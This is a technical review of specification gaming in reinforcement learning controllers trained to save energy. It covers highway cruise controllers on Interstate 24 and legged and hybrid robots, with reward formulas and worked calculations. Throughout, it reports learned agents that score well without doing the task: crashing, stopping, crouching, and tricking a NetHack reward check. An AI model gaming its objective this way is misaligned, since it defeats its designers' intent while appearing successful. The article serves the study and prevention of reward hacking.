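# Specification Gaming by Energy-Minimising Reinforcement Learning Controllers

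## How a controller learns from a reward, and what counts as gaming it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers use it to train controllers for physical systems such as cars, legged robots and cooling plants, and they often want those controllers to use little energy. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a controller scores well on the objective its designers wrote down in a way that defeats the one they intended. Energy objectives are prone to it because a machine at rest uses very little energy.

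A car controller rewarded only for saving fuel can score well on a busy highway by stopping. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, when they designed cruise controllers for Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which are slowdowns that arise in dense traffic for no apparent reason and waste fuel through repeated braking and accelerating. They call stopping the "degenerate energy-optimal solution" and added terms to the reward to discourage it. A degenerate optimum here is a best-scoring solution that avoids the task. The team foresaw the problem at the design stage and does not report that it occurred in simulation or on the road.

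### The parts of the learning problem

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the full set-up for such a car. The *state* is the whole traffic situation at a given moment, but the controller observes only part of it: the car's own speed now and over the last half second, the speed of the vehicle ahead, the gap (the bumper-to-bumper distance to that vehicle), and some delayed information about traffic further ahead. The *action* is an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, here a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 units each.

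The *reward* is the number the controller receives at each time step. For a car that only has to save fuel, it would be minus the fuel burned in that step. Lichtlé and colleagues averaged the fuel over a platoon of 25 vehicles, one automated car and the 24 simulated human-driven vehicles behind it, because they wanted to improve everyone's fuel economy.

An *episode* is one training run of the task, ended by a time limit, success or failure. In this case it was a 50-second piece of a longer recorded drive, with one decision per second. The controller learns to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less:

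G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ was 0.999, so the reward for the last of the 50 decisions still counted about 95 percent as much as the first. The time limit does more than discounting to make this controller short-sighted, since nothing that happens after the 50 seconds enters the sum.

Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, runs the current policy and compares the returns that followed different actions. It then adjusts the network in small steps to make the actions with better returns more probable. If the reward depends only on fuel use, and not on progress towards a destination, braking to a halt becomes more probable whenever it has led to less fuel burned.

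This procedure needs a lot of experience. Lichtlé and colleagues trained for 2,500 rounds of about 100 episodes each, or more than four months of continuous driving. In simulation this took about six hours on 90 processors, and the team could repeat it with different settings. Training on a real highway would also have put a randomly accelerating car among other drivers. Designers of physical controllers therefore do most of their training in simulation and then move the finished policy to the hardware.

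Jang and colleagues had earlier used detailed models of whole highways, but these were slow and needed careful calibration, so they built a simpler simulator for this project. A lead vehicle replays speeds recorded on a real drive on Interstate 24, and the other vehicles follow it in a single lane. Because the controller learns on this simplified highway, its designers have to check separately that what it learned holds on the real one.

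### A definition, and a test for rewards

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their main example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They use "specification" to include the reward function, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards that guide learning.

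Whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on what the designers intended, so a surprising behaviour is not necessarily gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in 2016 and helped it win the game. They place the two on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to say where on it gaming begins. The same difficulty applies to the highway car, which absorbs traffic waves by leaving a larger gap than a human driver would but obstructs the road if the gap is too large.

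A more exact treatment looks at the reward before any training has happened. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions: the true one, which expresses the intended objective, and the proxy, the measurable quantity that the controller optimises in its place. They call the pair *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. In symbols:

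J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return of a policy. Invented figures for the highway car show how this works. Suppose the proxy is minus the fuel burned, in millilitres, and the true reward adds one point for every ten metres travelled. Over one episode, ignoring discounting and the cars behind:

| Policy | Fuel burned | Distance | Proxy return | True return |
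|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive steadily (π) | 80 ml | 1,000 m | −80 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Stand still (π′) | 15 ml | 0 m | −15 | 0 − 15 = −15 |

Switching from driving to standing still raises the proxy return by 65 and lowers the true return by 35. The pair is hackable.

An incomplete proxy is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, this reversal cannot happen. Their rule of thumb for this example is that a designer may leave things out as long as everything omitted, taken together, matters less than any single thing included. A fuel-only reward fails that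 test badly because it omits completing the journey.

This condition is generally very hard to meet. Expected return is the sum, over every combination of state and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy is expected to get there. When two reward functions assign different values to these combinations, some change in behaviour nearly always raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is constant or the two rank every policy in the same order. They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists over a finite list of policies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 paper on faulty simulators, adds a small missing condition to this second theorem.) A neural network with continuously adjustable weights is closer to the unrestricted case than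 to a short list of policies.

This result concerns what could happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not establish whether the policy that training produces will be good or bad. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest that a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimisation. Hackability therefore gives a designer a reason to inspect the trained policy but cannot replace that inspection.

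### What gaming is not

A half-trained controller may also stop on the highway because training has not yet found anything better. Lichtlé and colleagues ran each experiment from four to eight different random starting points because some runs got stuck in local optima, policies that no small change improves even though a better one exists. To distinguish this from gaming, one can score the intended behaviour under the same reward. If steady driving would score higher than stopping, training is the problem. If it would score lower, as in the table, more training will not bring the driving back and may do harm. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which proxy and true return rise together for a while, then the true return collapses while the proxy keeps rising. For this to happen, the gaming policy only has to outscore the intended one under the proxy, even if it is not the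 best policy available.

A controller exploring by trial and error tries bad actions, some of which would run the car into the vehicle ahead. If the reward penalises collisions, training makes these accidents rarer, whereas it makes gaming more common. A crash can still be gaming if it increases the total reward, for instance by ending the episode early and so avoiding further penalties.

Simulator bugs are harder to separate from specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because the designers' assumptions about the physics were part of the specification. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls the problem model exploitation and defines it in parallel with the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Here the reward stays fixed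 and the model of the world varies, so that one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. For a physical controller, the practical question is whether the trick would still score well on the real machine. The sliding robot would lose its advantage on a real floor, but a stationary car burns little fuel on a real road too, so a better simulator would not fix that case.

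Tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. Stopping the car is not tampering, because the fuel measurement is intact and its low reading is correct. The controller in the highway simulator could only output an acceleration, so it had no way to interfere with the calculation of its reward. Krakovna and colleagues warn that designers cannot assume this separation outside a sealed simulator, because every real reward signal has a physical form that a system might affect. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise.

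### Flawed reward or under-constrained environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems and sorts the cases of reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first group, the reward is flawed, so the system earns points for the wrong thing while following the rules. In the video game CoastRunners, for example, a boat circled in a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. In the second group, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is under-constrained and lets the system bypass the intended task. The usual remedy is to change what earns points in the first group, and to fix the bug or enforce the unwritten rule in the second.

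The distinction is useful for choosing a repair, but the same behaviour can fall into either category depending on which repair is chosen. In one case from the strategy game StarCraft II, learning agents were supposed to control army units in small battles. They found that if they left the area under their control, the game's built-in program took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues list the case under environments. They add that the same behaviour would have gone under flawed rewards if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

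The stopping car is a borderline case of the same kind. Jang and colleagues added penalties for oversized gaps to the reward. They also added an override, a fixed rule that makes the car accelerate once the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, regardless of the network's output. The penalties make stopping less rewarding, while the override limits what the car can do. By the logic of *AI Finds A Way*, the stopped car belongs in both groups, and whether someone calls it a reward problem or an environment problem mostly depends on which repair they have in mind. The choice of repair matters because a controller can still hang far back behind moving traffic if the fuel saved outweighs the penalty, but the override prevents this.

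### Is this just bad engineering?

An engineer may reasonably object that the learner is not at fault, because the designer rewarded low fuel consumption but not transport, so the controller learned only to save fuel. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute such behaviour to misspecification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The objection is largely right for the stopping car. The loophole is obvious once someone thinks about it, and the highway team closed it in the design.

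Other loopholes are much harder to list in advance. *AI Finds A Way* describes a case in which researchers trained an agent on the dungeon game NetHack to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Its measured success rate was 40 percent, which was unprecedented. Recordings showed that the agent had stayed on the first level, killed and eaten a yellow mold, and begun to hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster on the screen change its appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted that as arrival. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this loophole.

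The reward had been just as defective for those earlier algorithms, but it had done no damage because they searched less well. An ordinary design mistake, such as a forgotten requirement in a conventional controller, causes trouble when circumstances happen to expose it, but a learning algorithm can find a defect in its reward by trying many behaviours and keeping whatever scores. Krakovna and colleagues expect careful specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can turn a slight error into an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. Dharna and colleagues advise treating a new objective as untrusted even after extensive testing. By the same reasoning, a fuel or energy reward that has worked well with one learning algorithm needs testing again when a stronger one replaces it.

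## Why standing still can be the best-scoring answer

A controller trained to save energy will learn to stop if three conditions hold:

1. The machine uses less energy at rest than it does while working.
2. The reward leaves out the work, or values it at less than the energy it takes.
3. The learning algorithm tries enough different behaviours to come across rest.

Rest is then a degenerate optimum. This argument depends on all three conditions, so a designer has to check each one for the machine in question.

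### Whether rest is the cheapest state

A stationary car with its engine running still burns fuel. Argonne National Laboratory measured between 0.2 and 0.5 US gallons an hour for passenger vehicles, or roughly 10 to 26 millilitres over a 50-second training episode. In the previous section's invented example, the stationary car burned 15 millilitres and the moving one burned 80. Idling therefore reduces the fuel saved by stopping, but stopping still uses the least fuel.

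Legged robots also use energy to stand, because their motors have to hold the body up. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) measured the current drawn by a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot drew 62 percent as much current standing as it did walking at half a metre per second. With two controllers that the team had trained to save energy, the figures were 34 and 45 percent.

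Many energy rewards give no penalty for standing still, because they measure mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed, and a motionless robot's joint speed is zero. Peri and colleagues penalised torque alone for this reason. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) combined joint power with squared torque. In 47 of 52 comparisons between two controllers on a real robot, the controller that scored lower on this combined measure also drew less from the battery.

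Lying down uses even less energy than standing still. Peri and colleagues tested a rival method for combining task and energy objectives in simulated humanoid tasks. The resulting policy fell over, barely used its motors, and earned almost no task reward. Designers often prevent this by ending the episode when the body drops too low.

The first condition can also fail, because a machine saves energy by stopping only if it has somewhere to rest. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for DoubleBee, a two-wheeled balancing robot with tilting propellers that carry part of its weight as it climbs a step. They estimate that hovering in place would take about 2.5 times the power of climbing. In their hardware trials, completed climbs of two steps used 823 joules on average, while the run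 that used the most energy, 1,788 joules, was one in which the robot jammed against a step.

### Energy per second, per metre and per trip

If the reward at each time step is minus the energy used, the controller is scored on energy per second. A stopped car can score best on that measure, but it would score poorly if the designer used energy per metre or energy per completed trip instead.

Moehle (2023), in *Optimal Racing of an Energy-Limited Vehicle*, gives a model that makes the comparison easy. His car weighs 1,500 kilograms and loses 5 kilowatts whenever the engine is on. To hold a steady speed of v metres per second, the engine must also deliver a drive power p against rolling resistance and air drag. In kilowatts, his parameters give

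p = (5v² + 0.491v³) / 1000

total power = 5 + p + 0.005p²

The figures below follow from these formulas. They leave out the energy needed to reach each speed, and they ignore the speed limits in Moehle's own example.

| Steady speed | Energy per second | Energy per metre | Energy for 5 km | Time for 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5.0 kJ | unbounded | never arrives | never arrives |
| 5 m/s | 5.2 kJ | 1,037 J | 5.2 MJ | 16 min 40 s |
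| 10 m/s | 6.0 kJ | 600 J | 3.0 MJ | 8 min 20 s |
| 15.5 m/s | 8.1 kJ | 521 J | 2.6 MJ | 5 min 23 s |
| 30 m/s | 24.3 kJ | 811 J | 4.1 MJ | 2 min 47 s |

The stopped car uses the least energy per second of the five, but it is the worst per metre because it still uses energy while covering no distance. Energy use per metre is lowest at about 15.5 metres per second, or 56 kilometres an hour.

Energy per trip ranks cars that arrive in the same order as energy per metre, but a car that does not arrive is harder to score. If the designer only adds up the energy used in a fixed period, an unfinished trip scores well. Li and colleagues guarded against this when they tested different energy weights in simulation, by comparing energy only between episodes in which the robot had climbed the same number of steps. Raising the weight from 0 to 8 cut the energy used in one-step episodes from 740 to 505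 joules. It also cut the share of episodes in which the robot climbed at least one step, from 52.6 to 11.8 percent. Averaging energy over all episodes would have made that drop look like an improvement.

Dividing energy by distance can also favour moving as slowly as possible. This would happen with Moehle's car if it lost no energy while idling. At one metre per second it would use 5.5 joules per metre, against 198 at 15.5 metres per second, and the five-kilometre trip would take 83 minutes. Moehle notes that his minimum-energy trip ends in finite time only because idling uses energy. Real robots have similar losses. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) distinguishes a robot's net power from its gross power, which includes consumption not directly related to walking. A reward calculated from joint power alone omits this overhead and so makes very slow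 walking look more efficient than it is.

Classical optimal control, the older method of planning a machine's motion from a mathematical model, avoids both problems by making arrival a condition of the task. Moehle's planner maximises the energy left at time T, subject to the requirement that the car has reached its destination by then:

maximise E(T) subject to x(T) ≥ x_end

A stationary car is not a valid solution to this problem, however much energy it saves. *Practical Implementation and Experimental Validation of an Optimal Control based Eco-Driving System* (2024) likewise fixes the distance, the travel time and the final speed before minimising an electric car's battery use. Fixing the distance and time also fixes the average speed, which rules out crawling. A reinforcement learning reward contains no such boundary condition unless the designer adds one.

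### What a metre of walking is worth

Most designers of walking robots do put the task into the reward, and then have to decide how much it is worth against energy. An influential early example is Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They trained controllers in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms, with this reward at each time step:

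r = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P

Here v* is the target speed, v the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed, ω the turning rate and P the mechanical power of the joints. The first term is a survival bonus that the robot receives at every step until it falls.

Fu and colleagues did not publish a comparison with standing still, but their figures allow one if we assume that their energy unit is the joule and ignore sideways motion and turning. At a target of 0.375 metres per second, the survival bonus is 7.5. A motionless robot loses 20 × 0.375 = 7.5 for missing the target, so it earns exactly zero. The trained robot walked at 0.353 metres per second in simulation and used 30.7 joules per metre, or 10.8 watts. It lost 0.44 for being slightly slow and 0.43 for energy, which leaves about 6.6. Standing still would beat this gait only if the energy weight exceeded about 0.65, roughly 16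 times the value Fu and colleagues chose.

At any speed up to the target, the survival bonus cancels the fixed part of the tracking penalty, and the reward simplifies to

r = v × (20 − wc)

where w is the energy weight and c the energy used per metre. Each metre earns 20 points and costs wc, so standing still wins once wc exceeds 20. Faster gaits use more energy per metre and reach this point sooner. The same calculation for all three speeds that Fu and colleagues trained gives:

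| Target speed | Speed reached | Energy per metre | Reward for moving | Weight above which standing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | 0.353 m/s | 30.7 J | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 m/s | 0.970 m/s | 41.2 J | 15.0 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.439 m/s | 90.7 J | 23.6 | 0.22 |

With an energy weight of 0.3, the two slower gaits would still score higher than standing still, but the fastest would not. These thresholds apply only to the gaits the robot learned. Under a heavier energy weight, training might produce a gait that uses less energy, or a slower one that misses the target speed but still scores above zero.

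Peri and colleagues saw a slowdown of this kind in a simulated dog. With an energy weight of 0.01, the dog did the running task about as well as with no energy penalty, but with a weight of 0.1 it moved very slowly. The 0.1 weight worked well when the dog only had to walk.

At the weight Fu and colleagues used, the energy term improved the robot's movement. The robot walked at the lowest target speed, trotted at the middle one and bounced at the highest. Nobody had programmed these gaits, which change with speed much as those of horses and sheep do. The same footfall sequences appeared on the real robot. When the team removed the energy term, the simulated robots tapped their feet at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out real motors. A controller can therefore minimise energy and still walk well, provided the reward for covering ground is large enough.

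### Stopping because training is incomplete

Fu and colleagues report that even under this reward, the robot first learned to stand still with minimal energy use, at around epoch 500 of 15,000, and then began to move forward using slightly more energy. Standing is probably easier to discover than a coordinated gait. Since walking earned far more reward, the robot stopped standing still with further training. An engineer who looked only at epoch 500 could have blamed the reward when the robot just needed more training.

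The opposite mistake is to miss a decline by testing too briefly after adding an energy term, since a controller that starts with a working behaviour may take time to lose it. Li and colleagues first trained the DoubleBee robot in simulation to climb without an energy penalty, then added the penalty for another 4,000 rounds of training. With the heaviest penalty, the robot ended up failing to clear a single step in most episodes.

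Designers can also make the intended behaviour easier to find. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) tilted gravity by up to five degrees early in training, so that a simulated humanoid on flat ground moved as if down a gentle slope. They later removed the tilt and the extra reward terms used with it. The robot learned sustained stepping sooner, and its final gait used 6.8 to 15.2 percent less energy per metre in simulation. On hardware the saving was 4.5 percent, which was within the variation between trials, or 16.3 percent when they also trained the robot to imitate recorded walking. Because the final stage of training used the ordinary reward, this technique helps a learner find a walk that already scores well, but would not help if standing still scored better.

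### Charging for energy by the metre

Fu and colleagues had to train a separate controller for each of their three speeds before combining them. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, wanted a single training run to produce one controller for all speeds. They found the earlier type of reward unstable for this purpose. Its penalties have no lower limit. The size of the energy penalty also changes with speed, so a given weight works only over a narrow range of speeds, as the falling thresholds in the table above illustrate.

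Their replacement divides power by the amount of motion:

R_energy = exp(−P / (1000|v| + 500|ω|))

For a robot moving in a straight line, P/|v| is the energy used per metre. The exponential keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a gait that uses less energy per metre scores closer to 1. Liang and colleagues multiplied this term by a weight α and added it to a speed-tracking reward that also has a maximum of 1. With α = 1, a Unitree Go1 walked at low speeds, trotted at medium speeds, and trotted with all four feet leaving the ground at high speeds, in simulation and on hardware. With α = 0, it bounced at every speed.

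Averaging over distance did not fully prevent the robot from standing still. When the team raised the energy weight α to 1.5, the simulated robot's speed dropped to zero whenever they commanded more than 1.9 metres per second. They took this as a sign that too large a weight sacrifices speed tracking.

The formula partly explains how this can happen. Mechanical power is zero at a standstill, so the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, and its value depends on how the programmer handles that case. If a motionless robot receives the full energy reward, it loses one point of tracking reward and gains at most α, so with α = 1 it cannot outscore a robot that tracks its target perfectly. With α = 1.5 it can, but only if moving uses more than about 1,100 joules per metre. The fastest gait that Fu and colleagues measured, on a similar robot, used 91. Something else probably contributed. Liang and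 colleagues also multiplied the whole reward by a factor that shrinks with collisions, jerky actions and body tilt, most of which a motionless robot avoids. Training may also have failed to find a fast gait.

An energy weight that is safe on one robot can be unsafe on another. The type of controller that Liang and colleagues designed was stable on the Go1 with weights up to 1.0. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a controller of this type and ran it on a real AlienGo, a larger four-legged robot. At an energy weight of only 0.5, the robot sank into a crouch, and its motors produced too little torque to support it.

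Issa and colleagues therefore split the job between two networks. One keeps the robot balanced and at the commanded speed, with no specific reward for saving energy. The other adjusts the gait twice a second, for example by changing the stepping frequency or body height, and is rewarded for using little energy per metre. The team also gave it a share of the first network's reward to prevent crouching. In simulation, this design used 27.7 percent less energy per metre on average than a single-network controller, although the single network used less below half a metre per second. On the real AlienGo, the new controller completed all ten test runs without a fall.

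Peri and colleagues removed the weight. Their training method calculates separately which changes to the network would improve the task reward and which would save energy. It then discards the part of the energy-saving change that would, to a first approximation, affect the task reward. In simulation, this used 64 percent less energy than a controller with no energy objective, with similar task performance. On the real Go2, their controller drew about 20 percent less current while walking than the team's best controller with a hand-tuned penalty. *ECO* (2026) instead sets a limit on energy use for humanoid walking.

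### How the end of an episode changes the sum

The return depends on the number of time steps as well as the reward per step, and a controller can often change that number by falling over or reaching its goal. A bonus on every step rewards the controller for prolonging the episode, while a penalty on every step rewards it for ending the episode early, which is why some simulated cars have learned to crash.

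*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, reduces this to three states. The learner can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. The best policy is to keep moving if each step earns +1, but changing only that reward to −1 makes it best to leave at once.

The survival bonus in the reward used by Fu and colleagues prevents falling over from scoring better than walking. Their episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, and ended early if the robot's body dropped below 28 centimetres or tilted too far. Without the bonus, the slow walk would earn about −0.87 per step, or about −380 over a full episode with their discount factor of 0.998. A robot that stood still and then toppled after 0.3 seconds would score about −220. With the bonus, walking earns about 2,900, while standing still and falling both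 earn roughly zero.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same effect in a simulated pendulum that the controller had to keep upright. When every step carried a cost and the episode ended if the pendulum tipped too far, tipping it over became a local optimum. Adding a survival bonus, penalising early termination, or converting the costs into rewards between 0 and 1 reduced the problem. Liang and colleagues later used this last form for energy.

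The size of the survival bonus also matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated two-legged walker. With no bonus, the learner struggled to find even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. A bonus of 1 gave the best walking when the experimenters scored the policies without any bonus.

A constant penalty is less dangerous when success is the only way to end an episode, because the controller can escape the penalty only by finishing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested this in simulated environments where a program learns its reward from demonstrations. All-positive rewards failed in every environment, and the episodes always ran to the time limit. All-negative rewards did well where only success ended the episode. In an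 environment where episodes could end in several ways, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes.

The DoubleBee robot received rewards at every step for staying upright and using its propellers sensibly, and these rewards stopped when it reached the goal. Li and colleagues warn that a policy could therefore score better by lingering near the goal than by finishing, although they do not report a run in which this happened. They estimated that the robot could earn about 9 points per step without making progress. An episode lasted at most 600 steps, or 12 seconds, so a robot that reached the goal at step 200 would give up about 3,600 points. Ignoring discounting, a fixed bonus of 1,000 points for reaching the goal would have outweighed the lost rewards only in the last 111 steps, a little over two seconds.

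Li and colleagues therefore made the prize depend on the time left:

goal reward = 1000 + 9 × (600 − t)

where t is the step at which the robot arrives. Arrival at step 200 now pays 4,600 points, which covers the lost income and leaves the original 1,000 as a reason to finish. They also penalised stalling near the target.

A prize this large gives the robot an incentive to reach the goal in any condition, including upside down. The robot therefore had to be upright, close to the right height and no longer rotating quickly to collect it. When Li and colleagues rescored the same simulated runs by horizontal distance alone, the success rate was up to 6.3 times as high. Many of the extra arrivals were robots that had fallen over or were still tumbling.

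## Highway cars trained to save fuel

The cruise controllers for Interstate 24 went through five versions. In simulation, cars running the early versions crashed, stopped or fell far behind the vehicle ahead, because these behaviours earned more reward than driving normally. The team then changed the reward, the information the network received and the limits on its actions. Jang and colleagues published the reward and the resulting behaviour at each stage. The version that drove on the highway in November 2022 controlled the car differently from the first four. The evidence for its fuel savings is much weaker on the road than in simulation.

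### Traffic waves and the CIRCLES project

When a driver in dense traffic brakes slightly, the driver behind often brakes a little harder. The disturbance grows as it passes from car to car, until vehicles further back stop and have to accelerate again. Traffic engineers call a line of vehicles that amplifies disturbances this way *string-unstable*. The resulting wave travels backwards along the road as cars drive forwards through it.

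The experiments in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) produced stop-and-go waves with 21 or 22 real cars on a circular, single-lane track 260 metres long. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a wave developed after about 90 seconds, and one car under automatic speed control then dissolved it. Fuel consumption fell by 43 percent and heavy braking by 98 percent. Jang and colleagues put the fuel savings in these experiments at 20 to 40 percent and attribute them to FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that holds a chosen speed unless the vehicle ahead is too close. The experiments used no learned controller, and the cars could not change lane on the closed track.

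*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how several research groups formed the CIRCLES Consortium in 2019 to try the idea on an open highway. The consortium tested four automated cars on Interstate 24 in August 2021 and about 100 in November 2022. For the larger test it built the Speed Planner, a central program that sends each car a target speed. The program's outside traffic data arrive about three minutes late and average the speed over roughly half a mile of road. A wave can move a long way in three minutes, so a car cannot smooth traffic just by driving at the target speed. The learned controller had to combine the target with what the car could sense.

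### A highway where nobody cuts in

The training simulator replays drives recorded on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24. *From Sim to Real*, by Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, uses 60 westbound recordings that cover 772 kilometres and 8.8 hours. Five simulated human drivers followed the automated car in training for the 2021 test, and 24 followed it in the later work.

Each simulated human follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for a driver's acceleration based on the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The team chose the model's settings so that waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second, or 65 kilometres an hour. If the simulated drivers had damped the waves themselves, the automated car would have had nothing to learn. The team also smoothed the fuel model so that a learner could not exploit the gear changes of a particular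 car.

In the training simulator, the lead vehicle replays its recording no matter what happens behind it, and no vehicle changes lane. On a real highway, other drivers may move into the space when a car drops 100 metres back, but in the simulator that space stays empty. A large gap therefore doesn't lower the car's reward unless the reward includes a penalty for it.

Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes when they tested the finished acceleration controller on six recordings it had not trained on. In these simulations, 4 percent of the vehicles were automated. On the recording with the most stop-and-go traffic, the improvement in miles per gallon fell from 20 to 15 percent once other drivers could cut in. On another recording, the improvement fell from 17 to 8 percent, but on two others it rose by about two percentage points.

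The reward was also a simplification. The team wanted to improve miles per gallon, but that figure is only known at the end of a drive, and reinforcement learning works poorly when rewards are so infrequent. The team therefore penalised the car for the fuel it burned at each time step, and a stationary car scores best on this kind of measure.

In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé and colleagues argue that the two measures are equivalent if the car must cover a fixed distance before the episode ends. That is correct, but their episodes ended after 100 seconds however far the car had travelled. The fuel term alone therefore gave the controller no incentive to move, and other parts of the design had to provide one.

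### Five versions of the reward

The table summarises the development history that Jang and colleagues published. All the behaviour in it occurred in simulation. The percentages are improvements in miles per gallon for the whole platoon.

| Version | Reward at each step | What the simulated cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minus the car's own fuel, minus squared acceleration | Crashed to avoid penalties and opened large gaps |
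| 2 | As version 1, plus a bonus of 1 and a penalty for reaching the gap limits | Kept crashing and opening large gaps; most controllers made fuel economy worse |
| 3 | As version 2, but counting the fuel of the car and 24 followers | Stopped crashing and stopping, but stayed at the largest gap allowed; +20% |
| 4 | As version 3, minus a small penalty that grows with the gap | Kept reasonable gaps; +23% |
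| 5 | Bonus of 1, minus squared acceleration, platoon fuel, distance from a target speed and a penalty for reaching the gap limits | Kept reasonable gaps; +23% |

Both terms in version 1 were penalties, so a crash that ended the episode also ended the penalties. The cars left large gaps because a car with plenty of room ahead can coast through a slowdown without braking much, which reduces both its fuel use and its acceleration penalty.

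The bonus in version 2 should have made longer episodes more rewarding, but the crashes continued. Jang and colleagues do not explain why, though the size of the new penalty may be one reason. *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward of the same form, used for the four-car test, with this penalty set at 2. With those numbers, a car outside the permitted range earns at most 1 − 2 = −1 per step. If it has not yet learned to return to that range, a crash still reduces its losses.

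Version 2 also failed because some controllers saved fuel for the automated car while the vehicles behind it used so much that the platoon as a whole saved nothing. The car's own score would not reveal this failure, since the reward did not measure the other vehicles' fuel use.

Jang and colleagues report that version 3 eliminated the "simulated crashes and stopping behavior" of earlier versions. The car now settled at the largest gap the rules allowed. The team did not regard this as a learning failure, and noted that the algorithm was successfully optimising a reward that matched their aims for fuel and comfort. Staying at the limit scored well because the reward did not yet include other road users' preference for a smaller gap. Lichtlé and colleagues later found that allowing a larger maximum gap generally saved more fuel but let fewer vehicles through.

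Version 4 added that preference as a small penalty. The platoon's improvement rose from 20 to 23 percent and the automated car's stayed at 27 percent, although the penalty could have increased fuel use. Version 4 also gave the network the Speed Planner's target speed, which may have helped it anticipate waves. The published figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

### The acceleration controller, term by term

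The first four versions all chose an acceleration directly. Lichtlé and colleagues give the coefficients of the reward for the finished acceleration controller:

r = −0.06E − 0.02a² − 0.6 × [gap outside the limits] − 0.005 × (h/v) × [h > 10 and v > 1]

E is the average rate of fuel use across the 25 vehicles, a is the acceleration after any override, h is the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres, and v is the car's speed in metres per second. Each square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The ratio h/v is the *time gap*, the number of seconds the car would take to cover the distance h.

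The figures below compare the sizes of the terms, assuming that E is in gallons per hour, the unit the team used in *From Sim to Real*.

| Term | Example | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Average of 2 gallons an hour, such as 60 mph at 30 mpg | 0.12 |
| Acceleration | Speeding up at 1.5 m/s² | 0.045 |
| Acceleration | Braking at 3 m/s² | 0.18 |
| Gap limits | Any gap outside the permitted range | 0.6 |
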